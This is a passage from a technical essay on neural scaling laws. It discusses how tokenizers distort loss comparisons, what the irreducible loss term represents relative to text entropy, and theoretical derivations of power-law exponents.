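Suppose two models assign the same probability to every text, and both score 0.9 bits per byte. The first has 4-byte tokens and a unigram score of 2.4 bits per byte, so its normalized loss is 4 × (0.9 − 2.4), or −6.0 bits per token. The second has 5-byte tokens and a unigram score of 2.2, so its normalized loss is 5 × (0.9 − 2.2), or −6.5. The second model appears better even though the predictions are identical. Normalized loss is divided by the number of tokens, which bits per byte had removed from the denominator.

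Tao and colleagues defended their loss by showing that it correlated with bits per character, which for any given text is a constant multiple of bits per byte. The correlation was 0.989 over 56 training runs, but the runs included models of six sizes, from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters outside the vocabulary tables. Larger models have lower losses by either measure, which is enough to produce a high correlation even if the two measures give completely different results when comparing vocabularies.

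Schaeffer and Koyejo recovered the 56 points from the published figure and compared only models of the same size. The correlations between the two measures then ranged from −0.61 to 0.48. When they subtracted each size's average from both measures and pooled all the runs, the correlation was 0.057. At every model size, bits per character was also lowest with the largest vocabulary in the study, 96,256 tokens, while the unigram-normalized loss was lowest with a vocabulary between 10,240 and 48,128.

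This is the same kind of check as Regnault's. Two thermometers may both show a rise when someone lights a fire, yet give different readings of which of two similar rooms is warmer. Researchers here wanted to make the second kind of comparison, between similar cases.

### Do larger models need larger vocabularies?

Tao and colleagues used the unigram-normalized loss to find the best vocabulary size for each compute budget C. They counted vocabulary parameters as the number of tokens in the vocabulary times the model's width, which includes only one embedding table. The best number of vocabulary parameters grew as C^0.42, while the best number of non-vocabulary parameters grew as C^0.50. If width grows as the cube root of the non-vocabulary parameters, the best vocabulary size grows roughly as their square root. Tao and colleagues estimated that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has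 a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, should have had one of at least 216,000.

The compute used by the output layer is a plausible reason. If the vocabulary of the two models from the section on counting parameters grows from 32,000 to 128,000, each text has 9 per cent fewer tokens, according to the formula that Tao and colleagues fitted. In the model with a width of 512, the larger output layer more than doubles the compute per token, so processing a text takes about twice as much compute. In the model with a width of 4,096, compute per token rises by only 6 per cent, and because there are fewer tokens, processing a text takes about 4 per cent less compute.

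Limisiewicz and colleagues got a different answer to a related question. They varied the compression rate, the average number of bytes per token, while barely changing the compute the vocabulary requires. Most of their models (988) read bytes and group them into segments of adjustable length inside the network. The best rate fell slightly as compute increased, from 3.69 bytes per segment at 10²⁰ FLOP to 3.33 at 2 × 10²¹.

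Models with ordinary tokenizers followed the same trend, but the evidence from them is weaker. The fitted curve gives them an optimal rate of about 4.1 bytes per token at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 2.8 at the largest budget, but no tokenizer in the study had a rate between 1.01 and 3.71. At the largest budget, a version of byte pair encoding with 90 per cent of its vocabulary disabled beat the full version by only 0.0013 bits per byte. The team also used the same learning rate for models of every size, and the work on the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws showed that untuned settings can change the slope of a trend.

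In an appendix, Limisiewicz and colleagues name three factors behind the contradiction, though they don't test them one at a time. Schaeffer and Koyejo are therefore not quite right that nobody has identified the factors.

In the earlier study, better compression required a larger vocabulary, and so more embedding parameters. Small models therefore did best with small vocabularies, and the best vocabulary grew with model size partly because the embeddings became a smaller share of the model. Once that share is negligible, this reason for growth disappears. Extrapolating the trend to 70 billion parameters is therefore doubtful, because it comes from models small enough for the share to matter.

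Byte pair encoding yields only about 3 to 4.5 bytes per token, according to Limisiewicz and colleagues, whose adjustable models covered 1 to 12 bytes per token. If the loss is lowest near 4, a study confined to the lower part of the range will mostly show the loss falling as tokens get longer and may miss the point where it rises again.

The earlier study tested all models on passages with the same number of tokens. A passage of 2,048 tokens covers about 6,100 bytes at 3 bytes per token and 9,200 at 4.5. Text near the start of a passage is harder to predict because the model has less context, so a model whose tokenizer produces longer tokens is tested on a larger share of easier text. The later study gave every model passages of 8,192 bytes.

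The appendix treats the two studies' losses as equally fair, but the choice of loss is probably a fourth cause. In the earlier data, bits per character improved up to the largest vocabulary at every model size, so that measure shows no best vocabulary size within the range and no sign that the best size grows with the model.

According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, the earlier study's released code also contains a mistake. One of the study's three methods fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula, and the code converted characters to tokens using V/1000 instead of V. For a model with 2.87 billion non-vocabulary parameters, correcting this lowered the predicted best vocabulary size from 35,000 to about 20,000. The corrected fit was about as good as the original. However, fits with the optimum fixed anywhere from 10,000 to 64,000 were nearly as good, so the data hardly determine the best vocabulary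 size.

### Tokens, bytes and the amount of data

The tokenizer also affects the data variable, D. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that English models made the best use of their compute with about 60 bytes of training text per parameter, at every average token length they tried. Their parameter count excludes the vocabulary tables and the layers that group bytes. Sixty bytes are 20 tokens if the average token is 3 bytes long, 13 tokens if it is 4.57 bytes and 5 tokens if it is 12 bytes. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter therefore holds only for some tokenizers. Bytes do better than tokens on the test of equally good ways of measuring, because the best ratio in bytes stays about the same when the tokenizer changes.

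Bytes don't work well as a unit of data across languages. The best ratio was 62 bytes per parameter for English, 96 for Russian and about the same for Hindi. When dummy bytes doubled the length of the English text, the best ratio rose to 91, but it would have doubled to 124 if only the real text mattered. Training models on six languages together moved the best ratio close to 70 for each language.

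*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares models that read single bytes with models that use a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and finds a less constant ratio of text to parameters. At equal training compute, the best byte models were smaller and generally used more text per parameter, about 3.2 times as much by one of the paper's figures and 1.5 to 3 times as much by another. Part of the difference may come from the training method, because the byte models read four bytes at a time for the first 30 per cent of training. They therefore covered 1.9 times as much text as they would have by reading single bytes for the same number of steps.

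In the same experiments, the comparison between tokenizers depended heavily on what was held fixed. The byte models had a lower loss in bits per byte at equal parameter counts, but the token models had a lower one at equal training compute. Only the byte models in these comparisons had the special training method and an extra table of representations for short strings of bytes. Both additions also helped token models when applied to them, though less, so the comparison at equal parameter counts somewhat favors the byte models.

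Even without these additions, a byte model would have an advantage at equal size, because it takes about four steps to process the text that a token model processes in one, and it uses all its parameters at each step. To test whether this extra computation mattered, Wang and colleagues passed the data through the same layers of the token models four times, which closed most of the gap.

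## The corpus and the irreducible loss

Expressing the loss in bits per byte standardises its unit but does not show how much of the loss a better model could remove. In the Chinchilla formula, the constant E is the part that no model can remove. With Epoch AI's constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 nats per token for Chinchilla, of which E is 1.817, or 92 per cent.

### Entropy and the guessing game

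The usual reading is that E is the entropy of the text. Suppose a source of text continues a sentence with "dog" or "cat", each with a probability of 1/2. A model with exactly these probabilities has an average penalty of 1 bit, and this is the source's entropy. A model that gives "dog" 3/4 and "cat" 1/4 has penalties of 0.42 and 2 bits, which average 1.21. The extra 0.21 bits are the cost of having the wrong probabilities. In general,

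L = H + KL

where H is the entropy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the cost of the model's errors. KL is zero if the model's probabilities match the source's and positive otherwise. If larger models with more text come ever closer to the true probabilities, KL shrinks towards zero and L towards H, so E should equal H. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, likewise treat the part of the error that no model can remove as noise.

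Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He defined entropy as the average number of binary digits per letter in the most efficient encoding. He began with existing tables of letter frequencies, which, according to *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014), gave 4.03 bits per letter without any context, 3.32 given the previous letter and 3.1 given the previous two. For longer contexts he turned to people, who implicitly know a great deal about the statistics of their language.

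Shannon showed a person a stretch of text and recorded how many guesses they needed to get the next letter right. As *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains, this gives bounds on the entropy rather than a direct estimate, because the guesser picks the most likely letter without giving its probability.

Suppose the first guess at the next letter is right 80 per cent of the time, the second 10 per cent and the third 10 per cent. The three most likely letters might always have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. Or the next letter might be certain 70 per cent of the time, with three letters equally likely the rest of the time. This would produce the same record of guesses, but the entropy would be only 0.3 × 1.58, or 0.48 bits.

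With 100 letters of context, Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists some later estimates. Cover and King had people bet on the next letter, so their bets gave probabilities as well as rankings, and got 1.25 to 1.35. Teahan and Cleary got 1.46 by compressing text, and Kontoyiannis got 1.77 by matching strings in a million characters by one author.

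### E in bits per character

To compare E with these figures, we need it in bits per character, the unit *LLMZip* (2023) also uses for language-model losses. An E of 1.817 nats per token is 2.62 bits per token, or about 0.65 bits per character at four characters per token. This is near the bottom of Shannon's range and half of Cover and King's estimate.

The result depends on token length. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) gives averages of 4 to 5 characters per token for several recent models. At 5 characters per token, E would be 0.52 bits per character, below Shannon's lower bound.

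That would not be a contradiction, because Shannon's bounds are for 100 letters of context, while Chinchilla could use up to 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters. On average, extra context can lower the entropy but not raise it. The texts also differ, since Shannon used 27 symbols, the letters and the space, while web text also has capitals, digits and punctuation. So the comparison shows that E is a plausible size for an entropy, but it is too loose to show that E is an entropy.

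E can also be higher or lower than the source's entropy, because it is the level at which a fitted curve flattens out. A model's average loss on the source, by contrast, is always at least the entropy, because KL divergence is never negative.

### Different values from similar data

E is sensitive to the fitting procedure. The original fit to the Chinchilla runs gave an E of 1.693, and Epoch AI's corrected fit gave 1.817. The two fits predict losses for Chinchilla that differ by only 0.05 nats, but the predicted excess loss, L − E, is 0.23 nats with the first and 0.16 with the second.

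Other studies have used different values of E. Gundlach and colleagues set it at 1.9 nats in their work on algorithmic progress. Saunders and colleagues estimated 2.6 to 2.8 nats for their spiking networks, depending on how they counted parameters. These studies used different texts and tokenizers, so their values needn't agree with Chinchilla's.

However, an E of 2.7 can't be the entropy even of the text in the spiking study, because an ordinary Transformer reached a loss of 2.671 on the same data. It could be a floor for spiking networks, if reducing every signal to a pulse or no pulse loses information that training can't recover. More likely, the estimate is poor. The three researchers describe the fit as degenerate, since it estimates five constants from only 19 runs.

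A better comparison from the same experiments is between the Transformer and RWKV, the network on which the spiking models are based. RWKV replaces attention with a running summary of the text. Without spikes, its loss was 0.15 to 0.17 nats higher than the Transformer's at all four compute budgets, while the Transformer's own loss fell from 3.20 to 2.67. If both networks were approaching the same floor with the same exponent, the gap should have shrunk in proportion to their loss above that floor. With a floor of 1.8, for example, it should have fallen from 0.17 to about 0.10.

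The steady gap suggests that the two networks have different irreducible losses or different exponents. The budgets cover only a 33-fold range, with one run per configuration, so the data can't show which.

### Why a web corpus has no single entropy

Shannon's theory gives a single entropy rate to a source that is stationary and ergodic. A source is stationary if its statistics are the same at every position, and ergodic if one long enough sample reveals the statistics of the whole. *Experiments on predictability of word in context and information rate* states that, as a consequence, nearly all long stretches of n characters have about the same probability, 2^(−Hn), where H is the entropy rate.

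A web corpus contains recipes, court rulings, computer code and much else, and even a very long court ruling reveals little about recipes. One can still average the entropies of the different kinds of text, but the average depends on their proportions, which are chosen by the people who assemble the corpus. If recipes had an entropy of 0.5 bits per character and poems 1 bit, an even mixture would average 0.75 bits, and a mixture of nine parts recipes to one part poems would average 0.55.

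Shannon put the entropy of ordinary literary English at about one bit per letter with up to 100 letters of context. Over longer stretches, he wrote, the figures become more erratic and depend more on the type of text. Scheibner and colleagues measured one model's loss on web pages, Wikipedia and poetry and found large differences between genres, with the loss per character clearly highest on poetry. They could not tell whether poetry is inherently harder to predict or whether the model had been trained on less text like it.

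Estimates that don't use neural networks also vary. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) gives 3.46 bits per word for a corpus of about a billion words of news and 1.50 for the much smaller Penn Treebank. The lower figure may be due more to the small sample than to the writing, because most four-word sequences in a small corpus occur only once, which makes them look predictable.

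The loss also depends on context length. Scheibner and colleagues measured how the loss per character fell as four models were given more of the preceding text. On web pages and Wikipedia it was still falling at about 10,000 characters, while on poetry it seemed to level off. They also counted pairs of characters without using a language model, and found slight correlations between characters thousands of positions apart. At least some of these long-range patterns are therefore in the text itself.

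Decades earlier, Hilberg had argued from Shannon's data that the entropy per letter falls as the inverse square root of the context length, which would mean it has no floor above zero. The new losses fall much more slowly than Hilberg's formula predicts, but Scheibner and colleagues consider them consistent with an eventual limit of zero. If the limit is zero, E can only be the entropy for a particular context length.

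Even for one context length, E is an average over positions. The first token of a training passage has no context, so the best any model can do there is to learn how common each token is. Pearce and Song use this as an example of irreducible loss. Longer passages would make such positions a smaller share of the total, so E would fall even though the text was the same.

Cleaning the corpus also changes E. Filters that remove garbled pages or lists of serial numbers should lower it, while filters that remove repetitive boilerplate should raise it. Duplicates can lower E because a large enough model can memorize a test page that also appears in the training data and predict the copy almost perfectly. If 5 per cent of the test tokens came from such pages, E would fall by about 5 per cent, from 1.817 to 1.73. This drop is nearly three-quarters of the difference between the two Chinchilla estimates.

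### How E changes the exponent

The value of E also affects the exponent for compute. If compute is split optimally between N and D, then

L = E + kC^(−γ)

where k is a constant. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law without E, so their exponent describes how fast the whole loss falls in percentage terms. To find what exponent such a fit should give near a particular loss, we differentiate log L with respect to log C and reverse the sign:

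apparent exponent = γkC^(−γ)/L = γ(1 − E/L)

With γ = 0.178, E = 1.817 and L = 2.7, this is 0.178 × 0.327, or about 0.058. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.057 for the raw compute count, before their correction for batch size. Two exponents that differ by a factor of three can therefore describe the same curve.

The match is partly luck, because the apparent exponent depends on the loss at which we calculate it. It would be 0.070 at a loss of 3 nats and 0.016 at 2 nats. A power law without a floor can fit a limited range well, but it will predict too much improvement beyond that range.

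Pearce and Song made the comparison properly, using the artificial training curves from their study of parameter counts. They fitted a power law without E to the best losses and excluded embeddings from the compute. The exponent was 0.069 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.066 with the original ones, for which γ is 0.155. Omitting E, excluding embeddings and using small models therefore together explain most of the gap between the two studies. Over this range, a power law without E fitted the simulated losses well when embeddings were excluded. Pearce and Song suggest that this may be why Kaplan and colleagues chose that form.

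The same problem affects anyone who assumes a value of E and then fits γ. Saunders and colleagues report the best loss of their spiking models at four budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Fitting a power law to the excess loss gives very different exponents for different floors:

| Assumed E (nats) | Fitted exponent γ | Predicted loss at 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 2.70 |
| 1.8 | 0.116 | 2.77 |
| 2.7 | 0.288 | 2.89 |

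All three fits have an R² above 0.99. Saunders and colleagues also trained one model at 10²⁰ FLOP, and its loss was about 2.76. This is weak evidence for an E near 1.8 rather than their own estimate of 2.7. With an E of 1.3, the predicted loss would have been 2.74, so a change of 0.03 nats in that one result would move the best value of E by about half a nat.

### Randomness for a limited observer

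Entropy also doesn't measure how hard a pattern is to find. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that looks random. If a 256-bit seed produces a million-bit output, the entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the program and the seed determine it completely. But if the generator is secure, an observer with realistic computing power who doesn't have the seed can't predict the next bit better than chance. A language model trained on such strings would stay at a loss of 1 bit per output bit, although the entropy per output bit is close to zero.

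Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore define information for an observer with a limited amount of computation. They consider every program P that can assign a probability to a dataset X within T steps, and choose the one that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the program, and the second is the number needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. For the best program, they call the first term the epiplexity of the data and the second its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. The pseudorandom string has almost no epiplexity but high time-bounded entropy. A string that just repeats 01 has little of either.

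Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. Their simpler estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. In the more rigorous method, a student network learns from text that a teacher network generates, and the researchers add up the differences between the two networks' predictions. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly.

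For data that follow the Chinchilla formula, the simpler method gives an epiplexity, with unlimited compute, of

β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1−β)

Here D is the size of the dataset. For 1.4 trillion tokens and Epoch AI's constants, the epiplexity is 61 billion nats, or about 11 gigabytes. The time-bounded entropy is more than 40 times as large, and most of it comes from E. E doesn't appear in the formula for epiplexity because the area under the curve depends only on differences between losses.

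Experiments with cellular automata show that an apparent floor can be far above the entropy. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that changes at each step according to a fixed rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. The starting row determines the answer, so the entropy of the answer given that row is zero. The models soon learned to predict the answer under rule 15 but made no progress under rule 30. Anyone who fitted E to the rule 30 losses would have concluded that the answers were entirely random.

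With rule 54, the loss fell slowly as the models learned approximate shortcuts. But above a certain compute budget, a network that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule rather than approximate it. A curve fitted to the networks that learned shortcuts could not have predicted this.

The order of the data can also affect the loss a model reaches. By Shannon's definition, a pair of items has the same entropy whichever comes first. Finzi and colleagues paired random rows with the rows that rule 30 produced from them in eight steps. Models that read the starting row first reached a loss equal to the entropy, but models that read the result first stayed above it.

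### Does "irreducible" have to name the learner?

The irreducible loss E of a fair coin doesn't depend on the learner, because no learner can average less than 1 bit per toss. For web text, the literature is less clear about what E describes. Pearce and Song call the loss "inherent in language", but they also list limitations of the learning algorithm among its possible sources. A fitted E describes at least a corpus, a kind of network and a context length. We could leave out the network only if different kinds of network had the same irreducible loss.

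Some evidence suggests that different models might have the same loss floor. Three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested had almost equal losses per character on web pages once they had seen more than 1,000 characters. These models came from different developers, used different tokenizers and had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. This resembles the agreement that Regnault looked for among thermometers. But all three models are Transformers, and equal losses today don't imply equal floors. The steady gap between RWKV and the Transformer also suggests that the floor may depend on the network. For now, any claim that a loss is irreducible should specify the learner.

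### Is excess loss a better variable?

In principle, excess loss, L − E, is a better candidate for a natural quantity than L. If E is the entropy of the text, L − E is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it measures only the model's errors. L also includes the unpredictability of the text, so a model with a high loss on poetry may be closer to the best possible predictions than one with a low loss on recipes. The power law in compute holds for L − E, not for L, and theories of simplified models also predict excess error.

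In practice, though, researchers usually estimate the irreducible loss, E, from the same curve they want to explain. They choose the value that makes the rest of the loss follow power laws, so the good fit of those laws is partly a result of that choice. The argument is not entirely circular, because one value of E has to work for every run, but the fit should still be interpreted with caution.

Errors in E also matter more as models improve. An error of 0.1 nats is about 11 per cent of the excess at a loss of 2.7 nats, but 64 per cent of the excess that Epoch AI's constants give for Chinchilla. The excess is therefore least certain for the largest models, where forecasters most need it.

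Temperature had a similar problem when it was measured only on an interval scale, before anyone knew where absolute zero was. One early way to estimate absolute zero was to extrapolate the volume of a cooling gas to zero, and the estimate was convincing because different gases gave nearly the same answer, about −273°C. Nobody has yet found that kind of agreement for E by extrapolating the losses of different networks on the same text.

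Until someone does, the difference between two models' losses on the same text is more reliable than either model's excess loss, because E cancels out. We can say that one model's loss is 0.05 nats lower than another's, but not that it has removed half of the reducible loss. When researchers generate the text from a source with known entropy, as in the eight-step experiment with rule 30, they can make both claims.

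## Simplified models in which the variables follow from theory

Nobody can calculate the excess loss for web text exactly, but researchers have invented simpler prediction problems where they can. In these problems, a power law in N or D follows from a few assumptions about the data, without curve fitting. These derivations are the best argument that the variables in scaling laws are natural.

### Adding up what a model hasn't learned

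Suppose a prediction task consists of many separate components, such as facts or patterns, numbered from the most to the least important. Learning component i lowers the error by i^−(1+a), where a is a positive constant. A model of size N learns the first N components and nothing else. Its remaining error is the sum of everything it missed:

(N+1)^−(1+a) + (N+2)^−(1+a) + (N+3)^−(1+a) + …

For large N, this sum is close to the area under the curve x^−(1+a) from N to infinity, which is

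N^−a / a

The excess error therefore follows a power law in N with exponent a. If a is 1, the components have importances of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. After 10 components, the formula gives a remaining error of 0.1, and the exact sum is 0.095.

The result depends on how importance varies across the components. If each component were half as important as the one before, every new component would halve the error, a much faster decline than any power law gives. If a thousand components were equally important, the error would fall linearly and reach zero at the thousandth.

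Fitted curves don't determine whether N or N² is the right count. This derivation shows that the right count is the number of components learned, and that the exponent describes how quickly the components lose importance. In principle, one could measure that rate without training a model.

### Random features and kernels

Real tasks don't come with numbered components, but for some models one can calculate them. If each photograph in a large set is treated as a list of pixel values, statisticians can find the combination of pixels that varies most, then the one that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The amount of variation in each combination is its eigenvalue, and the list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) plotted spectra for small colour photographs and for Wikipedia text. Both fell roughly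 as a power law from about the tenth eigenvalue on.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, showed how such a spectrum affects the error of a linear model. A "teacher" computes each answer as a weighted sum of a very large number of features of the input. A "student" is given only N combinations of those features and learns weights for them by minimizing the squared error. With unlimited examples, the remaining error is the part of the teacher's answer that the student's features can't express. If the spectrum falls as i^−(1+a), this error falls as N^−a. Their shortest argument is the sum above, though they mistakenly print the constant as a instead of 1/a, which doesn't affect the exponent.

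If the student has all the features but only D examples, the error falls as D^−a. The two exponents are equal because swapping a random choice of features for a random choice of examples turns one problem into the other. The same results hold for kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between examples. Bahri and colleagues tested these results on images of handwritten digits, using features from random networks. The exponents they measured for N and D both agreed with the one they calculated from the spectrum. The spectrum doesn't depend on the student's losses, so this agreement is an independent check.

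The covariance matrix of photographs with 3,072 pixel values each has at most 3,072 eigenvalues, yet larger models keep improving. Maloney and colleagues found an explanation in random features, which they made by taking many random weighted sums of the pixels and setting every negative result to zero. These features extended the power law past the 3,072nd eigenvalue, while the weighted sums alone did not. How far the power law reached depended on the number of features or the number of examples, whichever was smaller.

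Maloney and colleagues then solved a model in which the data come from M hidden components with a power-law spectrum. The solution has the same overall shape as the curves for language models, including the plateau when either features or data run short. The best strategy is to increase features and examples in equal proportion, as the Chinchilla rule does for parameters and tokens. The power law breaks down once either number exceeds M. They noted in 2022 that experiments on language models hadn't yet shown this breakdown.

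Bahri and colleagues also offer a reason why spectra should follow power laws. They suppose that the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface and that a model divides it into regions and makes a simple prediction in each. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, so the exponent should be proportional to 1/d. For networks that fit a linear function to each region, it should be about 4/d. The exponents closely matched this prediction when the team generated data with a chosen d, but the match was less clear for standard collections of photographs.

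For language, the formula gives different values of the dimension d depending on the fit. Epoch AI's exponent of 0.348 for N implies a d of about 11, while the 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues, who left out the irreducible loss, implies 53.

### Quanta of knowledge

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the sum to language. It assumes that a model learns indivisible pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or a rule of arithmetic, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th quantum is useful in a share of cases proportional to k^−(1+a), and each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount in the cases that need it, the excess loss after n quanta is proportional to n^−a.

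Relating n to N and D requires further assumptions. If every quantum occupies the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for N is a. If a model needs a certain number of examples to learn a quantum, rarer quanta require more data. The number of quanta learned then grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the exponent for D is a/(1+a). With a = 1, multiplying the number of parameters by 100 would divide the excess loss by 100, but multiplying the amount of data by 100 would divide it by only 10.

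The quanta model predicts unequal exponents for parameters and data, whereas the linear model predicts equal ones. The original Chinchilla constants fit the quanta model better, since it predicts a data exponent of 0.25 from α = 0.34, close to the published β of 0.28. Epoch AI's corrected constants fit the linear model better, since α (0.348) and β (0.366) are nearly equal, while the quanta model predicts a β of 0.26. The corrected fit is the better one, but neither theory describes a Transformer closely enough for this comparison to be strong evidence for either model.

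In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) explain why the data exponent can vary. If component r occurs with a frequency proportional to r^−z and contributes r^−b to the loss, this exponent is (b − 1)/z, so it depends on both how rare the components are and how much they contribute to the loss. The quanta model is the case b = z = 1 + a.

Michaud and colleagues tested their idea on 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. Task frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. With larger networks or more data, the average loss fell roughly as predicted, although single tasks went from unsolved to solved quite suddenly.

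The evidence from real language models is weaker. For most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting such a token requires several quanta. This is possible, but it makes the quanta hard to count. They also measured an exponent of 0.083 for N on Pythia models, near Kaplan's 0.076. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted those losses and added an irreducible-loss term to the fit, the exponent nearly doubled.

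Michaud and colleagues assume the power law in the quanta's frequencies. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive it from percolation theory, the study of how random connections form clusters. He imagines a grid of all possible inputs and links neighbours that call for the same behaviour. The clusters are small when there are few links, but past a threshold, one grows far larger than the rest. At the threshold, the cluster sizes follow a power law, and each cluster acts as a quantum. In a space of six or more dimensions, the theory gives a = 1, which is far above the exponents for language models, but Brill's measure of model size isn't the parameter count.

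### What the theories count

The three main variables in these theories are the number of components or features a model can learn, the number of independent examples, and the excess error. They resemble N, D and L respectively, but none is quite the same.

A random-feature model with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 features contains 30.7 million random weights, but its size in the theory is 10,000, the number of features. Maloney and colleagues argue that the number of features equals the number of parameters in extremely wide networks, because each parameter changes so little in training that the network behaves like a linear model with one feature per parameter. But Simon and colleagues point out that such linear models don't learn new features as real networks do, and often overestimate how much data a network needs.

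Other theories need a conversion from their own variable to parameter count. Michaud and colleagues assume a fixed number of parameters per quantum. Brill states his law in "effective degrees of freedom" and leaves their relation to parameters open, since it may depend on the architecture. If the number of components a model learned grew as the square root of its parameter count, the exponent for N would be half of a. The choice between N and N², which the component sum seemed to settle, therefore also depends on the conversion.

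In one case, the theory favours width over parameter count because width gives a simpler law. When data are the bottleneck and a network is already very wide, Bahri and colleagues predict that the gap between the loss and its plateau is proportional to 1/width. They found this exponent of 1 with several architectures and datasets. At a fixed depth, the parameter count N grows roughly as the square of the width, so the same law has an exponent of 1/2 in N.

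D has a similar problem, because neighbouring tokens in a text aren't independent examples. The theories support measuring L as the excess over a floor, but most of them use squared error instead of cross-entropy. Zhao and Ren show that this can matter, because for the same limit on how far a model's answers are from the truth, the guaranteed exponent is twice as large for squared error as for a loss proportional to that distance.

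These models hardly use FLOP. Maloney and colleagues solve directly for the best weights, which in effect assumes unlimited compute. The quanta model includes training time, but in steps rather than FLOP. Zhao and Ren add compute through the formula C ≈ κND, where only κ depends on how one counts operations. In these models, C is the compute needed for a given N and D, and it has no separate effect on the error.

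### A power law without one in the data

All these derivations assume a power law in the data or, in Brill's case, derive one. In January 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues reported an experiment using data designed to have no power law. They generated a random graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, in which every pair of nodes was equally likely to be connected. A typical node therefore has about 13 neighbours, and few nodes have many more or fewer. At each step, a random walk moves to one of the current node's neighbours, all with equal probability. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law, and the influence of past steps fades exponentially.

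The researchers treated each node as a token and trained two-layer Transformers to predict the next node in walks of 50 nodes. They tried 14 learning rates and three random starting points for each configuration and kept the lowest loss. To predict as well as possible, a model only has to learn which neighbours each node has.

The losses still followed power laws above a floor, with average exponents of 1.03 for N and 0.75 for D. Exponential curves fitted much worse, with a mean squared error about 7 times as large for N and 24 times as large for D. The team then repeated the experiment with data that increasingly resembled language:

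| Training data | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on a random graph with about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Walks on a random graph with 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Token sequences generated from the frequencies of word pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer Transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer Transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Educational web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

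The derivations still show that a power law in the data is enough to produce one in the loss, but the experiment shows that it isn't necessary. Researchers therefore can't infer from a smooth scaling curve that language consists of components whose importance follows a power law. The data do affect the exponents, which change a good deal from row to row.

On the random walks, the Transformers improved more slowly with D than a program that just counts how often each step occurs. Such a program estimates each probability with an error proportional to 1/√D. Excess cross-entropy grows as the square of that error, so it falls as 1/D whatever the data look like. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) accordingly calls every power law with an exponent of −1 "trivial". The Transformers' exponent for D was 0.75, so their scaling was not trivial in this sense, and counting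 doesn't explain why the loss depends on N.

The idea that larger models have room for more components doesn't explain the power law in N well either. The graph has only 106,584 possible steps, counting both directions along each edge, while a two-layer model with a width of 128 already has about 1.4 million parameters, most of them in its table of nodes. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that small models can often represent a good solution but fail to find it in training. They add that the power law might vanish with the best training method for each model size. If they are right, N partly measures how easy a network is to train.

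The experiment's exponents depended on the range of sizes in the fit, and the random-graph results required careful tuning of the training settings. Power laws might also form inside the network during training, even though the data contain none, in which case part of the older explanation would still hold. Nobody has checked this for the random walks yet.

### Where the exponents come from

The dispute over data has continued. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates how loss falls with data to two statistical properties of natural language. Such properties might predict the exponent for language before anyone trains a model, as the spectrum did for handwritten digits.

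*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) looks for the cause in the network instead. Transformers use a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities. When one option should get nearly all the probability, the training signal through softmax fades as a power law. In small artificial models, this fading made the loss fall with an exponent of 1/3, even though the data contained no power law. That exponent is close to Epoch AI's β of 0.366, but well below the exponents for D on the random graphs.

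*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) generalizes the idea, hypothesizing that classes of networks and datasets share fixed exponents and that changes in data or architecture affect only the coefficients. If so, the exponents may be the most natural quantities in the subject. A single class is hard to reconcile with the table above and with the evidence that LSTMs and Transformers have different exponents.

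Simon and colleagues are optimistic that a theory will settle such questions. They call test loss the most important measurement of a learning system, and they expect a simple explanation for it because it seems to depend on only three numbers within an architectural family. They propose a science of "learning mechanics" that would derive averages such as test loss from the training process, much as physics derives the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They concede that nobody knows what determines the exponents. Lavie and colleagues are more cautious about the word "law", since the exponents may not be universal properties of the data.

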